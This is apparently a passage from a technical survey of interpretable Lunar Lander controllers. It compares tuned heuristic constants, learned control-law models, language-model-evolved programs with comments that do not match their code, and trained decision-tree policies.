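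Suppose a search tried 100 controllers like the one in the earlier example, which earns 230 points in nine flights out of ten and zero in the tenth, for a true average of 207. If their luck was independent, the best of them would score about 20 points above that average. The real gain from luck is probably smaller, because similar controllers tend to crash on the same terrains. The original constants get no such advantage, since their author chose them without seeing these terrains. Part of the improvement that Eriksson and colleagues found could therefore be a fit to the 50 flights.

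*GIBBON* tunes seven constants to reduce fuel use and tests the result on a separate set of 100 starting conditions. Controllers tuned on a small, fixed set of starts did not perform well on those 100. *GIBBON* therefore also tests a search that can add new random starts as it runs, and this search found good settings using at most 15 of them.

At the other extreme, *Constrained Bayesian Optimization Under Partial Observations* (2023) fixes a single terrain and a single start. It removes fuel from the score and instead requires fuel consumption to stay below 40. A controller tuned this way may need little more than one good flight path, so the result gives very little evidence of how it would handle a different starting push.

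Eriksson and colleagues also observed that the simulation can be sensitive to tiny perturbations. A change in the third decimal place of a gain might therefore turn one crash into a landing and raise the mean return by several points. The extra digits would help only on that terrain. The easiest safeguard is to test the tuned controller on new terrains, then round its numbers and test it again.

### Weights without a fixed meaning

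Tuned numbers are hard to read even if they work on every terrain. Seven of the original constants and the added parameter w9 matter only through their ratios. Multiplying w5 through w12 by the same positive number scales both corrections and both deadband limits equally, so the four-action version still chooses the same actions.

The search range contains many scaled versions of the original controller. Its largest scalable constant is 1.0, so a search could return it with these eight numbers all doubled or all divided by ten. One run might produce a gain of 1.0 on the angle error and another 0.05, although the two controllers fly identically. A reader who compared only those gains would wrongly conclude that the first controller responds twenty times as strongly.

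The benchmark therefore has eleven degrees of freedom, not twelve. A developer can remove the redundancy by holding w5 at 0.5 and tuning the rest. The search then doesn't have to identify distant settings that are equivalent. This argument doesn't apply to the continuous version, where the size of each correction sets the throttle.

Some parameters can also become inactive. If w9 is smaller than both deadband limits, it has no effect on any action. The lean limit, w3, has no effect if the target lean never reaches it. The tuned value of an inactive parameter is arbitrary, but readers can't tell this from the number alone.

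Limiting the parameters to between 0 and 2 preserves the meaning of some but not others. No gain can become negative, so the controller never aims to steer the lander away from the centre, and falling faster can never turn the main engine off. However, four-fifths of the range for w3 lies above the original limit of 0.4 radians. With w3 at 2 radians (115 degrees), the author's comment about 0.4 radians would be false, and the controller could aim for a lean at which the main engine pushes the lander towards the ground.

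Tuning may also break the properties proved in the audit. If w9 is greater than w12, which happens in half of all uniformly random settings, the left engine fires after touchdown whenever the main engine does not. The side engines then no longer stay off during contact, and the controller no longer treats left and right symmetrically. Anyone who tunes the constants therefore needs to rerun the property checks, even though the code's structure is unchanged.

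### Recovering a physical reading

The same algebra that explained the original constants can explain a tuned set. The method is to convert the parameters into quantities that don't change when all eight scalable parameters grow together. The table gives eleven such quantities, which together determine every action. Its last column uses an invented setting for illustration:

w1 = 0.6, w2 = 0.9, w3 = 1.5, w4 = 0.6, w5 = 1.2, w6 = 1.8, w7 = 0.9, w8 = 1.5, w9 = 0.02, w10 = 1.2, w11 = 0.3, w12 = 0.06

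| Quantity | Formula | Original | Invented setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target lean per unit from the centre (radians) | w1/10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Sideways prediction time (seconds) | 2 w2/w1 | 4 | 3 |
| Lean limit (radians) | w3 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Slope of the target height | 0.667 w4 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Turning prediction time (seconds) | 0.4 w6/w5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Smallest angle error corrected (radians) | w12/w5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
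| Angle error that counts as much as 1 unit a second of falling (radians) | w8/(7.5 w5) | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Rise in the descent limit per unit of height | 1.125 w7/w8 | 1.125 | 0.675 |
| Descent limit at the pad (units a second) | 7.5 w11/w8 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Descent limit after contact (units a second) | 7.5 w11/w10 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| Turning correction after contact, relative to its deadband limit | w9/w12 | 0 | 0.33 |

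Some raw numbers in this example are misleading on their own. The controller now corrects angle errors half as large as before, even though the side engines' deadband limit rises from 0.05 to 0.06, because the gain on the angle error has more than doubled. The main engine's limit is six times its old value, but the descent limit at the pad only doubles, because the gain on vertical velocity has tripled.

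The formula for the descent limit at the pad also shows why most random settings are poor. Only about 5% of them have a limit as low as the original 0.75 units a second, and half have a limit above 7.5.

Formulas alone can't show which parameters take effect in flight. The lean limit of 1.5 radians, which seems dangerously high, would rarely, if ever, apply, because this controller's target lean would be only about 1.3 radians even at the edge of the screen and at the greatest initial sideways speed. A developer can check by counting how often each limit and each branch takes effect in recorded flights. Changing each of the eleven quantities by 10% and flying over new terrains would then show which values the return depends on.

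This procedure recovers what the controller does, and the developer can rewrite the comments to match, but it recovers less about why each value was chosen. A descent limit of 1.5 would be chosen because it scored well alongside ten other values on a particular set of flights. That is a weaker reason than an engineering argument about what the legs can survive, but it is more than the original file records for its 0.05. Anyone with the terrain seeds, the search range and the program could repeat the search and check whether it produces the same value.

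### Tuning the craft together with the controller

Narain, Mak and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Design Space Exploration of Nonlinear Systems*, extended the search from the controller to the lander. They tuned fifteen numbers. Seven described the craft, including its engine powers, leg dimensions and leg springs. Four were controller gains, the proportional and derivative terms for height and angle. The other four set the starting position and push. A design had to land safely, use no more than 75 units of fuel and take no more than 10 units of time.

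The method trains a small neural network to predict the simulator's outputs, then translates the network into linear constraints, some with whole-number variables. A solver uses these constraints to find the best design according to the network's predictions. The method tests that design in the simulator and adds the result to the training data. Several networks can run in parallel and share their results.

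| Method | Best return |
|---|---|
| Narain and colleagues, 1 network | 437 |
| Narain and colleagues, 5 networks | 470 |
| Narain and colleagues, 10 networks | 465 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 395 |
| Nelder–Mead, a classical search method | 410 |
| Random search, 1,966 designs | 446 |

Random search beat both Bayesian optimisation and the new method with one network here, so the advantage of a sophisticated search was modest. The returns are far above 285, but they don't imply better landings. A lander that starts further away or moving faster can gain more points from the shaping reward. The search could choose the start, so it could raise the return without improving the controller.

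Joint tuning also makes the meaning of each gain depend on the craft. The same lean produces more sideways acceleration with a stronger main engine, so a gain that was conservative on the old lander could make the new one overshoot. A reader therefore needs the craft's values to interpret the controller's, even though all fifteen numbers keep their names.

### Learning physical quantities inside a control law

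Another approach keeps a standard control law and learns the numbers that go into it. In an early version, Lu, Squillante and Wu (2019, *A General Markov Decision Process Framework for Directly Learning Optimal Control Policies*) learn the control law's own coefficients. For the lander, these are twelve weights linking six state variables to two control directions, plus two offsets. A search program adjusts these 14 numbers to raise the return. The average return passed 200 within 20,000 episodes, and the plain linear controller scored better in testing than three more complicated forms.

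Each weight in this controller describes how strongly one measurement affects one direction of thrust. Chen, Squillante and colleagues (2024), in *A General Control-Theoretic Approach for Reinforcement Learning*, go a step further back and learn a model of the lander's motion, from which they calculate the weights. They use a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard method in control theory. It starts from a linear model and a cost:

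rate of change of x = Ax + Bu

cost = the total over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu

Here x is the list of state variables and u the list of engine commands. The matrices Q and R set the penalties for being away from the target and for using the engines. The best command for this model is u = −Kx, where K = R⁻¹BᵀP and P solves the equation

AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0

Chen and colleagues fix the entries of A and B that follow from general physics, such as the fact that velocity is the rate of change of position. Fifteen unknown numbers remain, in three equations:

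sideways acceleration = a0 vx + a1 vy + a2 θ + a3 ω + b0 × side command

vertical acceleration = a4 vx + a5 vy + a6 θ + a7 ω + b1 × main command

turning acceleration = a8 vx + a9 vy + a10 θ + a11 ω + b2 × side command

Each number's place determines what it represents. The coefficient a2 is the sideways acceleration caused by a lean, b1 is the lifting effect of the main engine, and b2 is the turning effect of the side engines. Training starts from random values between 0 and 1. The program calculates K, flies the lander, estimates how a small change in each of the fifteen numbers would affect the return, adjusts the numbers and repeats.

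The method learned quickly on the continuous version of the lander. The table compares its mean return with those of DDPG and PPO, two widely used methods for training neural network policies.

| Episodes | Chen and colleagues | DDPG | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −129 | −337 | −404 |
| 100 | 101 | −145 | −260 |
| 150 | 259 | −154 | −189 |
| 500 | 280 | 133 | −97 |

Five hundred episodes is a short training run for a neural network, so these results show more about how fast the methods learn than how well they can eventually fly. Passing 200 points within 150 flights is still remarkably fast compared with the 20,000 flights in one run of the twelve-parameter benchmark. The tasks differ in that the continuous lander can fire both engines at once, but the assumed control law clearly accounts for much of the fast learning.

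The names given to the learned numbers can mislead a reader. On the three other tasks in their study, Chen and colleagues found considerable differences between the learned numbers and the true physical values, yet the controllers performed about as well as ones calculated from the true values. They present this as robustness, which is correct as far as performance goes. But a number labelled as the effect of a force may be far from that effect, and a reader can't detect the error from a good return.

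The same can happen on the lander, because the fifteen unknowns affect its flight only through K, which has twelve entries, so different sets of physical values must produce the same controller. The model also has no constant term to represent gravity. If the program receives the state variables as Gymnasium supplies them, the fixed entries are wrong too. A velocity of one unit changes the horizontal position by 0.5 a second and the height by 1.125, while an angular velocity of one unit changes the angle by 2.5. The model sets all three factors to one, so the learned numbers have to compensate for the error.

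A reader can still test whether a parameter matches its physical name. An engineer can fire a side engine for one step in the simulator, measure the change in turning speed and compare it with b2. There is no such test for w5, because its value has no meaning without the other seven scalable parameters. After converting the state to consistent units, the engineer could also fix b2 at its measured value before training. This would leave fourteen numbers to learn and guarantee that b2 matches its name.

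## Having a language model rewrite the controller

Tuning changes only the heuristic's constants. A language model can also add a term, replace a formula or start again with a different plan. The result is still a short Python function with variable names and comments, so it looks as readable as the original. But the search that produces such programs usually selects them by score alone, and the score doesn't depend on whether the names and comments are accurate.

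### Evolutionary search with a language model

Evolutionary search keeps a pool of candidate programs, makes new ones from the best of them and discards the worst. Older methods altered pieces of code at random, and most random changes produce programs that don't run. A language model has been trained on a lot of human-written code, so the programs it writes usually run and often make sense.

Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, give a clear early account of the method for control tasks:

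1. A person writes a description of the task, a starter controller and a function that scores any controller in simulation.
2. The search program picks two high-scoring controllers from the pool and puts them in a prompt, labelled as successive versions. The prompt ends with the header of an improved version, which the model has to complete.
3. The model writes the new controller.
4. The simulator runs it and computes its score.
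5. The search program adds promising controllers to the pool, discards those that fail to run, and returns to step 2.

The language model never changes, so all the improvement is in the pool of programs. Bosio and Mueller ran ten pools side by side and periodically refilled the weakest with programs from the others, which helps the search avoid settling on one mediocre idea. Each run produced about 10,000 programs and took about ten hours on one graphics card.

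One run produced a controller for swinging a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. Far from upright, the controller pushes in whichever direction the pendulum is already swinging. Within 0.5 radians of upright, it switches to PD control.

### Evolving the heuristic itself

Hu and colleagues, whose programs 20 graduate students found readable, used a method called multimodal LLM-assisted evolutionary search (MLES) and started their lander search from the Gymnasium heuristic. Each member of their pool has four parts: the code, a one-sentence "thought" stating the idea behind it, a score, and a picture of a flight. The picture overlays semi-transparent frames to show the lander's path and lean from start to finish.

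Four kinds of prompt produce new programs. One asks for a program entirely different from its parents, and another for a program that differs from them but keeps an idea they share. The other two show the model a picture of a parent's flight and ask it to analyse the flight, then either revise the program's logic or adjust its parameters. Hu and colleagues added the pictures because a score can hide bad behaviour. In their car-racing task, two programs each covered the whole track, but one swerved far off it on the last bend and drove back.

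The pool held 16 programs, and the model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each run made 2,000 requests and flew every new program from the same five starts. The final test used ten other starts, and the researchers repeated each experiment five times. They also trained two kinds of neural network for the same number of flights, one with PPO and one with DQN, a method that learns to estimate the value of each action. The score was

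0.6 × (mean return / 200) + 0.2 × (1 − fuel / 100) + 0.2 × success rate

where a flight succeeds if its return is at least 200, and fuel above 100 counts as 100.

| Controller | Training starts | Test starts |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic (the seed) | 0.629 | 0.653 |
| DQN network | 1.017 | 0.508 |
| PPO network | 1.032 | 0.846 |
| Same search without pictures | 1.053 | 0.776 |
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 |
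| Vote among the final 16 MLES programs | 1.032 | 0.901 |

The heuristic was the only controller that did not get worse on the new starts, because nobody had fitted it to the old ones. The DQN scored lower than the heuristic after 10,000 training flights.

These scores are easier to judge when converted to landings. If a successful flight returns 280, a crash returns zero and fuel use averages 30, each extra success in ten flights adds about 0.10 to the score. The evolved program's gain over the heuristic then equals one to two more successes in ten flights. The PPO network's lead over the evolved program equals one more success in about 40 flights. Each score is an average over 50 flights, so the test doesn't show which of the two is better.

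By the same conversion, the heuristic succeeded in about five of its ten test flights. Zhu and colleagues measured a 90% success rate for it, and a controller that reliable would very rarely do so badly in ten flights. The two studies may have used different time limits or definitions of success, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over the seed would appear under Zhu and colleagues' conditions.

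Hu and colleagues also describe a score above 1 as a sign that every landing was safe. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because nine successes and one crash would score about 1.08 under the same assumptions.

The heuristic was a valuable starting point. Without it, GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.667 on the training starts after 2,000 requests, hardly better than the heuristic's 0.629. A newer model, GPT-5-mini, reached 1.013 without the heuristic and 1.065 with it. The two prompts that used pictures mattered just as much. Without them, the search found nothing better than the heuristic and finished at 0.629.

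The vote among 16 programs had the best test score, but it is somewhat harder to read than a single program. A reader can follow each program, but would have to work through all 16 to explain one action of the group.

### The seed and the result compared

Hu and colleagues print the best program from their lander search. It has the same layout as the heuristic, but nearly every number is different.

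| Line | Heuristic | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|
| Target angle | 0.5 s[0] + 1.0 s[2], within ±0.4 | 0.5 s[0] + 0.5 s[2], within ±0.6 |
| Target height | 0.55 × size of s[0] | 0.3 × size of s[0] + 0.7 s[3]² |
| angle_todo | 0.5 (target − s[4]) − 1.0 s[5] | 1.6 (target − s[4]) − 1.2 s[5] |
| hover_todo | 0.5 (target − s[1]) − 0.5 s[3] | 1.3 (target − s[1]) − 0.4 s[3] |
| angle_todo after contact | 0 | 0 |
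| hover_todo after contact | −0.5 s[3] | the value above, minus 0.4 s[3] |
| Main engine deadband | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Side engine deadband | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The function also receives the previous state and the previous action, which the heuristic never had, but the evolved program ignores both. Converting the constants to physical quantities gives a clearer comparison:

| Quantity | Heuristic | Evolved program |
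|---|---|---|
| Sideways prediction time (seconds) | 4 | 2 |
| Turning prediction time (seconds) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Smallest angle error corrected (radians) | 0.10 | 0.094 |
| Smallest turning speed corrected at the target angle (radians a second) | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Descent limit at the starting height (units a second) | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Descent limit at 4 units (units a second) | 5.25 | 5.9 |
| Descent limit at the pad (units a second) | 0.75 | 1.3 |
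| Distance from the centre at which the lander may come down to pad level (units) | 1.8 | 2.6 |

Halving the gain on sideways speed is the edit worked out earlier, which brings faster settling and a small overshoot.

The only new term, 0.7 s[3]² in the target height, resembles a stopping distance. A craft falling at speed v and slowing at a steady rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. In physical units the new term is 0.083 vy², the stopping distance for a deceleration of 6 units per second squared. At full thrust, the main engine slows a falling lander at about 7 units per second squared, so the constant is close to what an engineer would calculate from the engine's thrust, with a small margin. The model may have derived the constant this way, or the search may have kept the value that produced the best landings.

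The new term improves the descent. The heuristic's speed limit at first tightens faster than the engine can slow the lander, but the evolved limit never requires a deceleration of more than 6, which the engine can supply. The evolved limit is curved, much like the one Yang derived by hand. It is stricter than the heuristic's above about 5.7 units and looser below.

However, the square is the same for positive and negative speeds, so the term also raises the target height when the lander is rising. In the state (0, 0, 0, 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0), the lander is level with the pad and climbing at 5.25 units a second. The height correction is 1.3 × 0.343 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.166, which is above the deadband, so the main engine fires and pushes the lander up even faster. If the lander were motionless at the same point, the engine would stay off. This breaks one of the properties that the heuristic satisfies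 in every state: if the main engine fires, it would also fire if the lander were falling faster. An ordinary flight would never climb that fast so low down, so the fault would not have lowered the score of any training flight. Squaring only downward speeds would remove the fault and leave every descent unchanged.

Two other changes affect landings away from the pad. A motionless lander four units from the centre now sinks to about 0.3 units above pad level before the main engine holds it up, compared with 0.8 for the heuristic. Based on the terrain code, the chance that the ground there is above the height where the engine holds the lander rises from about 12% to 35% on each side.

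The program also keeps the height term after a leg touches the ground, whereas the heuristic drops it. A lander at rest on level ground three units from the centre has a height correction of 1.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.117, so its main engine fires again. It may hop towards the pad, which would be useful, or keep burning fuel without coming to rest. A reader could not predict either outcome from the comment beside this line, "Stronger adjustment for vertical speed reduction".

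### Comments that no longer match the code

One of the two changes described in the program's thought is greater sensitivity to vertical velocity, and the code implements it. When the lander is falling at 6 units a second, a small increase in speed changes the height correction nearly four times as much as in the heuristic.

The other is "lowering the action thresholds to enable quicker decisions". Both thresholds are in fact higher than in the heuristic, rising from 0.05 to 0.10 for the main engine and from 0.05 to 0.15 for the side engines. The gains also rose, and how quickly the program acts depends on both. If the lander isn't turning, the angle error needed to fire a side engine is nearly the same, at 0.15/1.6 = 0.094 radians against 0.05/0.5 = 0.10 before. If the lander is at its target angle but turning, the angular speed needed is 0.15/1.2 = 0.125 in the state's units, against 0.05/1.0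 = 0.05. The evolved program is therefore slower to act against a rotation, because it lets the lander turn 2.5 times as fast before it responds.

The thought may still have been true when the model wrote it. The model was given parents from the pool rather than the original heuristic, and the phrase "further increase" suggests a comparison with one of them. If that parent had side-engine thresholds of 0.2, the new program did lower them. Checking this requires a full version history, because the finished file contains only the description of the last edit. Hu and colleagues traced the ancestry of their best car-racing program, so their search does keep such a history.

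Some of the line comments misdescribe the code. The comment "Increased sensitivity for right engine" is on a line that leads to action 1, which the function's docstring lists as the left engine. The comment "Maintain upright position priority" is on the line that sets the turning correction to zero after contact. This switches off the side engines, the only means the lander has of turning itself upright.

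Thoughts do help the search. Without them in the prompts, the average training score fell from 1.090 to 1.038. But a thought can help the model write its next program and still mislead someone who reads the final program on its own.

### A 59-line policy from 2026

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, evolved lander programs without starting from the heuristic. They used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model from 2024, with a pool of ten programs, and scored each program by its average return over ten flights. They compared three ways of writing the prompts. FunSearch shows the model a series of programs from worse to better and asks it to continue the series. EoH uses five specialised prompts for tasks such as combining two programs or adjusting parameters. EvoEngineer adds flight statistics, descriptions of common failures and hints about the task to the prompt.

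| Method | Requests to the model | Mean return | Returns above 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 45 | 9 | 22% |
| EoH | about 45 | 6 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 67 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | about 200 | 144 | 70% |
| PPO network | none | 214 | 60% |

The longer run used about a million simulation steps, the same as the PPO network's training, and its best program had 59 lines. Guo and colleagues conclude that evolved code can have a higher success rate than a network but a lower average return.

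The evidence that the program succeeds more often than the network is weak. If each success rate comes from ten flights, as the scores do, the program succeeded seven times and the network six. The true rates could then plausibly be from 40% to 89% for the program and from 31% to 83% for the network. Guo and colleagues also describe no separate set of test flights, so the program's score may partly reflect luck in the flights used to select it.

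These figures, which the paper calls landing success rates, count flights with returns above 200. The averages suggest that the two controllers failed in different ways. If successful flights averaged 260 for both, the program's other flights averaged about −130, which means crashes, while the network's averaged about 145, which is more typical of landing safely far from the pad or hovering until time ran out. On these figures, the network probably crashed less often than the program.

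The PPO baseline was also modest, trained with a library's default settings for a million steps. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) measured a publicly available PPO network for the lander at 263.9.

The comparison leaves out the heuristic, which has about half as many lines as the evolved program and may well land more often. The two existing measurements of the heuristic's success rate disagree, and including it would also have provided a third.

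### A drift correction in the wrong direction

Guo and colleagues print a simplified excerpt of the 59-line program. It divides the descent into three zones by height and applies a list of rules in each. In the middle zone, where s[1] is between 0.2 and 0.6, a rule commented "correct rightward drift" selects action 3 if s[0] is above 0.1 and s[2] is above 0.15.

This can be checked against the physics in *lunar_lander.py*, which subtracts 2 from the action number to get a direction, so action 3 gives +1. For an upright lander, this places the engine 0.4 units left of the midline and pushes the lander to the right. Because the engine sits above the centre of mass, the push also tilts the lander clockwise, to the right. A lander that is right of the pad and moving right would therefore speed up away from the pad, and its tilt would make the main engine push it right as well. The rule would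 also stay active, because the push keeps its condition true.

The heuristic fires the opposite engine to the excerpt. In the state (0.15, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0), the lander is 1.5 units right of the centre, drifting right at 1 unit a second and falling slowly. The heuristic's turning correction is +0.1375 and its height correction is slightly negative, so it selects action 1, which leans the lander left, while the excerpt selects action 3.

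When the lander leans left, the excerpt's tilt rules correctly fire action 3 to turn it back to the right. The mistake affects only the rules about position and drift, including one near the ground that fires action 3 whenever the lander is more than one unit right of centre.

The engines' names probably contribute to the confusion. On a real spacecraft, a thruster on the right side pushes the craft left, but in Lunar Lander "right" describes the direction of the push. LLM4AD's *Control Strategy for Lunar Lander*, the documentation for a lander task in a library for designing algorithms with language models, has the reverse mistake. Its example program takes action 1 when the angle is above 0.2, which tips a left-leaning lander further left.

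A one-step experiment would confirm the direction. Two flights start from the same seed, and the lander takes action 3 for one step in the first and does nothing in the second. The first lander should end the step moving about 0.05 units a second to the right and turning clockwise, both relative to the second. One step is enough because the engine's random variation is too small to reverse the push.

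It is harder to know whether the fault affected the 70% result. Guo and colleagues say the full program also has rules for turning speed and leg contact, and one of these might override the faulty rule.

Even in the excerpt, the drift rule would seldom run in an ordinary descent. The upper-zone rules let the lander fall at 7.5 units a second, so it enters the middle zone at about that speed. The main engine then has priority until the lander slows to 3.75. At a deceleration of 7, slowing that much takes about 3 units of height, but the middle zone is only 2.7 units deep, so the lander usually leaves it before the drift rule can run. A rule that almost never runs has almost no effect on the return, so selection by return can't remove it, however wrong it is.

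### Treating comments as claims to test

Hand-written comments can be wrong too, but the person who wrote the heuristic at least watched it fly and presumably believed his comments. Evolved code can be produced without anyone understanding it. A language model writes the comments, and the code is kept because of its score, so the comments are best treated as hypotheses.

Most comments in a controller are specific enough to test. A comment about direction, such as "correct rightward drift", can be checked with one simulated step. To check a comment about sensitivity, the reader divides the threshold by the gain in both the old and new programs. To test whether a rule matters, the reader can count how often it runs over a few hundred flights, then delete it and fly the same seeds again. If neither the actions nor the returns change, the comment describes something the controller doesn't do.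 Siboni and colleagues' steel-mill controller would fail this test because its gentle final passes never happen.

Bosio and Mueller did a similar clean-up on their second task, in which a controller moves a cup to catch a ball on a string. The evolved program was a long list of conditions, several of which compared positions with 0.8. The cup can move only 0.25 units from the centre in each direction, so those branches could never run. After removing them, they could see that the program hardly moved the cup sideways and caught the ball mainly with a vertical stroke.

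They then watched the ball in flight and noticed that it often bounced off the side of the cup. They added two lines that lower the cup slightly when the ball is well above it. Over 10,000 attempts with the same random seed, the modified program missed the catch far less often. The evolved program had no useful comments, so they worked out this repair by simplifying the code and watching it run.

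People's restatements need checking too. Bosio and Mueller restate their pendulum controller as a formula that, near upright, sets the push to 5 × angle − 0.9 × turning speed. Under the paper's equation of motion, the first term would push the pendulum away from upright. The code is correct, but the formula apparently drops a minus sign that the code uses when computing the angle.

### Stronger models

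GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were already well behind the leading models when these lander studies appeared, and more recent models write much better controllers. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a description of each task's state, actions and reward, but not its physics. In each round, the model wrote ten controllers, then reflected on the results of the best one before writing more. The final programs matched or beat the best standard learning method on 15 of 19 tasks, and on 11, finding them took less than a tenth as much simulated experience. The programs did worse on simulated robots where the controller must set a force for every joint.

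For all the robot tasks, the model wrote proportional controllers and then tuned their constants. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill caution that most of their tasks are public, so the model's training data may have included solutions. They replaced one maze after the model reproduced its layout from published documentation. The Lunar Lander heuristic has also been public for years, so a model that writes a good lander controller may be partly reproducing one from its training data.

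Wei and colleagues produced the clearest recent result for the lander itself when they tested coding agents in November 2026. A coding agent is a language model that can write files, run programs and read their output. In each session, an agent had one hour to write a controller in a single Python file, without neural networks or gradient-based learning. The agent could test its controller on a few visible seeds, but the controller's final grade was based on seeds the agent had never seen.

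Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each attempted two lander tasks three times, and all 12 sessions passed. One task was an ordinary landing. The other required a return of at least 258.9, five points below that of the public PPO network, and safe flights under three changes to the physics. The best controllers outperformed the network, returning 274 and 281 against its 263.9. The one that returned 274 was a PD or PID design, the same family as the heuristic.

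Wei and colleagues also calculate that a controller passing on all five visible seeds could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If it passes on 40 seeds, the bound falls to about 7%. Their grader measures how the controller flies but doesn't check whether its comments are accurate, so these results don't show whether stronger models also describe their programs better.

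In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the simulator and the reward fixed, and the agent may edit only the controller's source code. They report that these controllers match or beat deep reinforcement learning on 10 of 13 benchmarks. In *MEMENTO*, Sygkounas and Aregbede (2026) let the search evolve the scoring program as well as the controller. A reader then has two generated programs to check, because a fault in the scoring program would select for the wrong behaviour. The best *MEMENTO* policy for a simulated robot arm also ran on a physical one.

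*Code to Control* (2026) divides the work differently for continuous control, with the language model writing the policy's structure and a numerical optimiser setting its parameters. Some of Wei and colleagues' agents divided the work the same way without being told to. On two simulated walking robots, every controller that matched the trained network's return was a linear formula whose gains came from a search program the agent wrote during the session. The agent could explain the formula's form and why it treated the left and right legs symmetrically, but the individual gains were learned weights, and their meaning was limited in the same way as that of the lander's tuned constants.

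## Learning a small readable policy directly

A language model can write a controller in almost any form, so a reader has to check each new program for dead branches and wrong comments. A researcher can instead fix the form before training, for example as a short formula or a tree with eight leaves, and let an optimiser find the best policy of that form. This limits the policy's size, although its numbers may still be hard to explain.

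Small readable policies are hard to train because they contain choices that don't change gradually. Neural networks learn from gradients. The program estimates how a small increase in each weight would change the return, then moves every weight slightly in the better direction. But a question in a tree tests either height or speed, and its answer is yes or no. A tiny change in its threshold usually leaves every action the same, so the gradient is zero. *SPOT* (2025), which presents a method for training tree policies, describes finding a good tree as a combinatorial problem that is generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Researchers avoid these abrupt choices, make them gradual during training, or score complete policies without using gradients.

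### Linear policies

A linear policy computes one weighted sum of the state variables for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. During training, the sums become probabilities that change smoothly with the weights, so the policy has no discrete choices to learn. The number of state variables and actions determines its size. With eight state variables and four actions, it has 36 parameters, including one constant per action.

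*ReShap* (2026) prints linear policies for the lander, apparently fitted to agents that had already been trained. In one of them, the largest weight in the main engine's sum is −66.1, on vertical velocity, so a faster fall favours the main engine, as in the heuristic. The side engines are easier to read by subtracting the right engine's sum from the left engine's, because only the difference decides between them. Leaving out the leg contacts, the difference is

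0.29 − 4.4 s[0] + 3.5 s[1] + 34.1 s[2] + 4.6 s[3] − 125.5 s[4] − 48.8 s[5]

As in the heuristic, drifting right favours the left engine, and leaning or turning left favours the right engine. The sign on horizontal position is the opposite of the heuristic's, so being right of the pad slightly favours leaning further right. This is possibly because position and velocity vary together in recorded flights, so a fit can give one of them a misleading sign. Lipton's example of flu risk and vaccination has the same cause.

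A linear policy also can't express the heuristic's target height, which rises with the lander's horizontal distance from the pad on either side. To express it, a policy needs at least one test of which side the lander is on.

### Trees with a controller in each leaf

*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) introduced interpretable continuous control trees, which combine such questions with linear formulas. The 2023 paper with the user study described earlier extends that work. Each question in a tree compares one variable with a threshold, and each leaf holds one short linear formula per engine command. The designer decides in advance how many variables a formula may use.

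Earlier methods trained a soft tree and converted it afterwards. A soft question doesn't choose a branch. It computes

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

where x is the state, w a list of weights, b an offset and α a steepness. The tree then blends its leaves, giving one branch the weight y and the other 1 − y. Gradients exist everywhere, but every variable influences every question and every leaf influences every action. To make the tree readable, the program keeps only the largest weight in each question and turns the smooth curve into a step.

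On the lander, the readable trees produced by this conversion behaved differently from the trained soft trees and performed far worse. Paleja and colleagues measured an average return of 289.0 for soft trees with linear leaves and −126.6 for the same kind of tree after conversion. With constant leaves, the average return fell from 226.4 to −451.6.

Interpretable continuous control trees avoid the mismatch by making the conversion at every step of training. Suppose a question has weights of 2 and 1 on two variables, an offset of 1 and a steepness of 1. A smooth function turns the weights into shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and the program rounds these to 1 and 0, which selects the first variable. If that variable equals 2, the program computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which is positive, so the tree takes the left branch. The question is therefore whether the first variable is above 0.5.

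Rounding has no useful gradient, so the program uses a substitution called the straight-through trick:

choice = hard choice + soft choice − frozen copy of soft choice

The last two terms cancel, so the tree always acts on the hard choice. When the program calculates gradients, it treats the frozen copy as a constant, so the gradient of the soft choice remains. The unselected variable can therefore gain weight and eventually replace the selected one. The tree uses the same trick to choose the branch at each question and the variables in each leaf.

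The gradients come from soft actor-critic, or SAC, a standard learning method that trains a separate neural network to estimate how good each action is. For the lander, that network had two hidden layers of 256 units. It is used only during training, so the finished tree runs without any network.

A common alternative adds random noise to each choice so that the program explores other variables. With noise, trees with one variable per formula averaged 113.2 instead of 190.1, and their average fell to −20.1 after the final conversion to hard choices.

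### Leaves and active variables

The lander results are for the continuous version and are averaged over five training runs. The parameter counts are the researchers' own and include the choices of variable.

| Policy | Variables per formula | Parameters | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 32 leaves | 0 (constants) | 157 | 192.4 |
| Tree, 8 leaves | 1 | 69 | 190.1 |
| Tree, 8 leaves | 2 | 101 | 258.4 |
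| Tree, 8 leaves | 3 | 133 | 275.8 |
| Tree, 8 leaves | all 8 | 165 | 300.5 |
| Small network | – | 110 | 231.6 |
| Medium network | – | 222 | 288.7 |
| Large network | – | 68,610 | 298.5 |

The best tree matched a network with about 400 times as many parameters. Allowing a second variable gave the largest single gain, 68 points, and further variables gave smaller gains. This is probably because PD control needs both an error and its rate of change, and a formula with one variable can respond to height or to falling speed, but not both. In the continuous version, the heuristic uses three variables in its main-engine formula and four in its side-engine formula.

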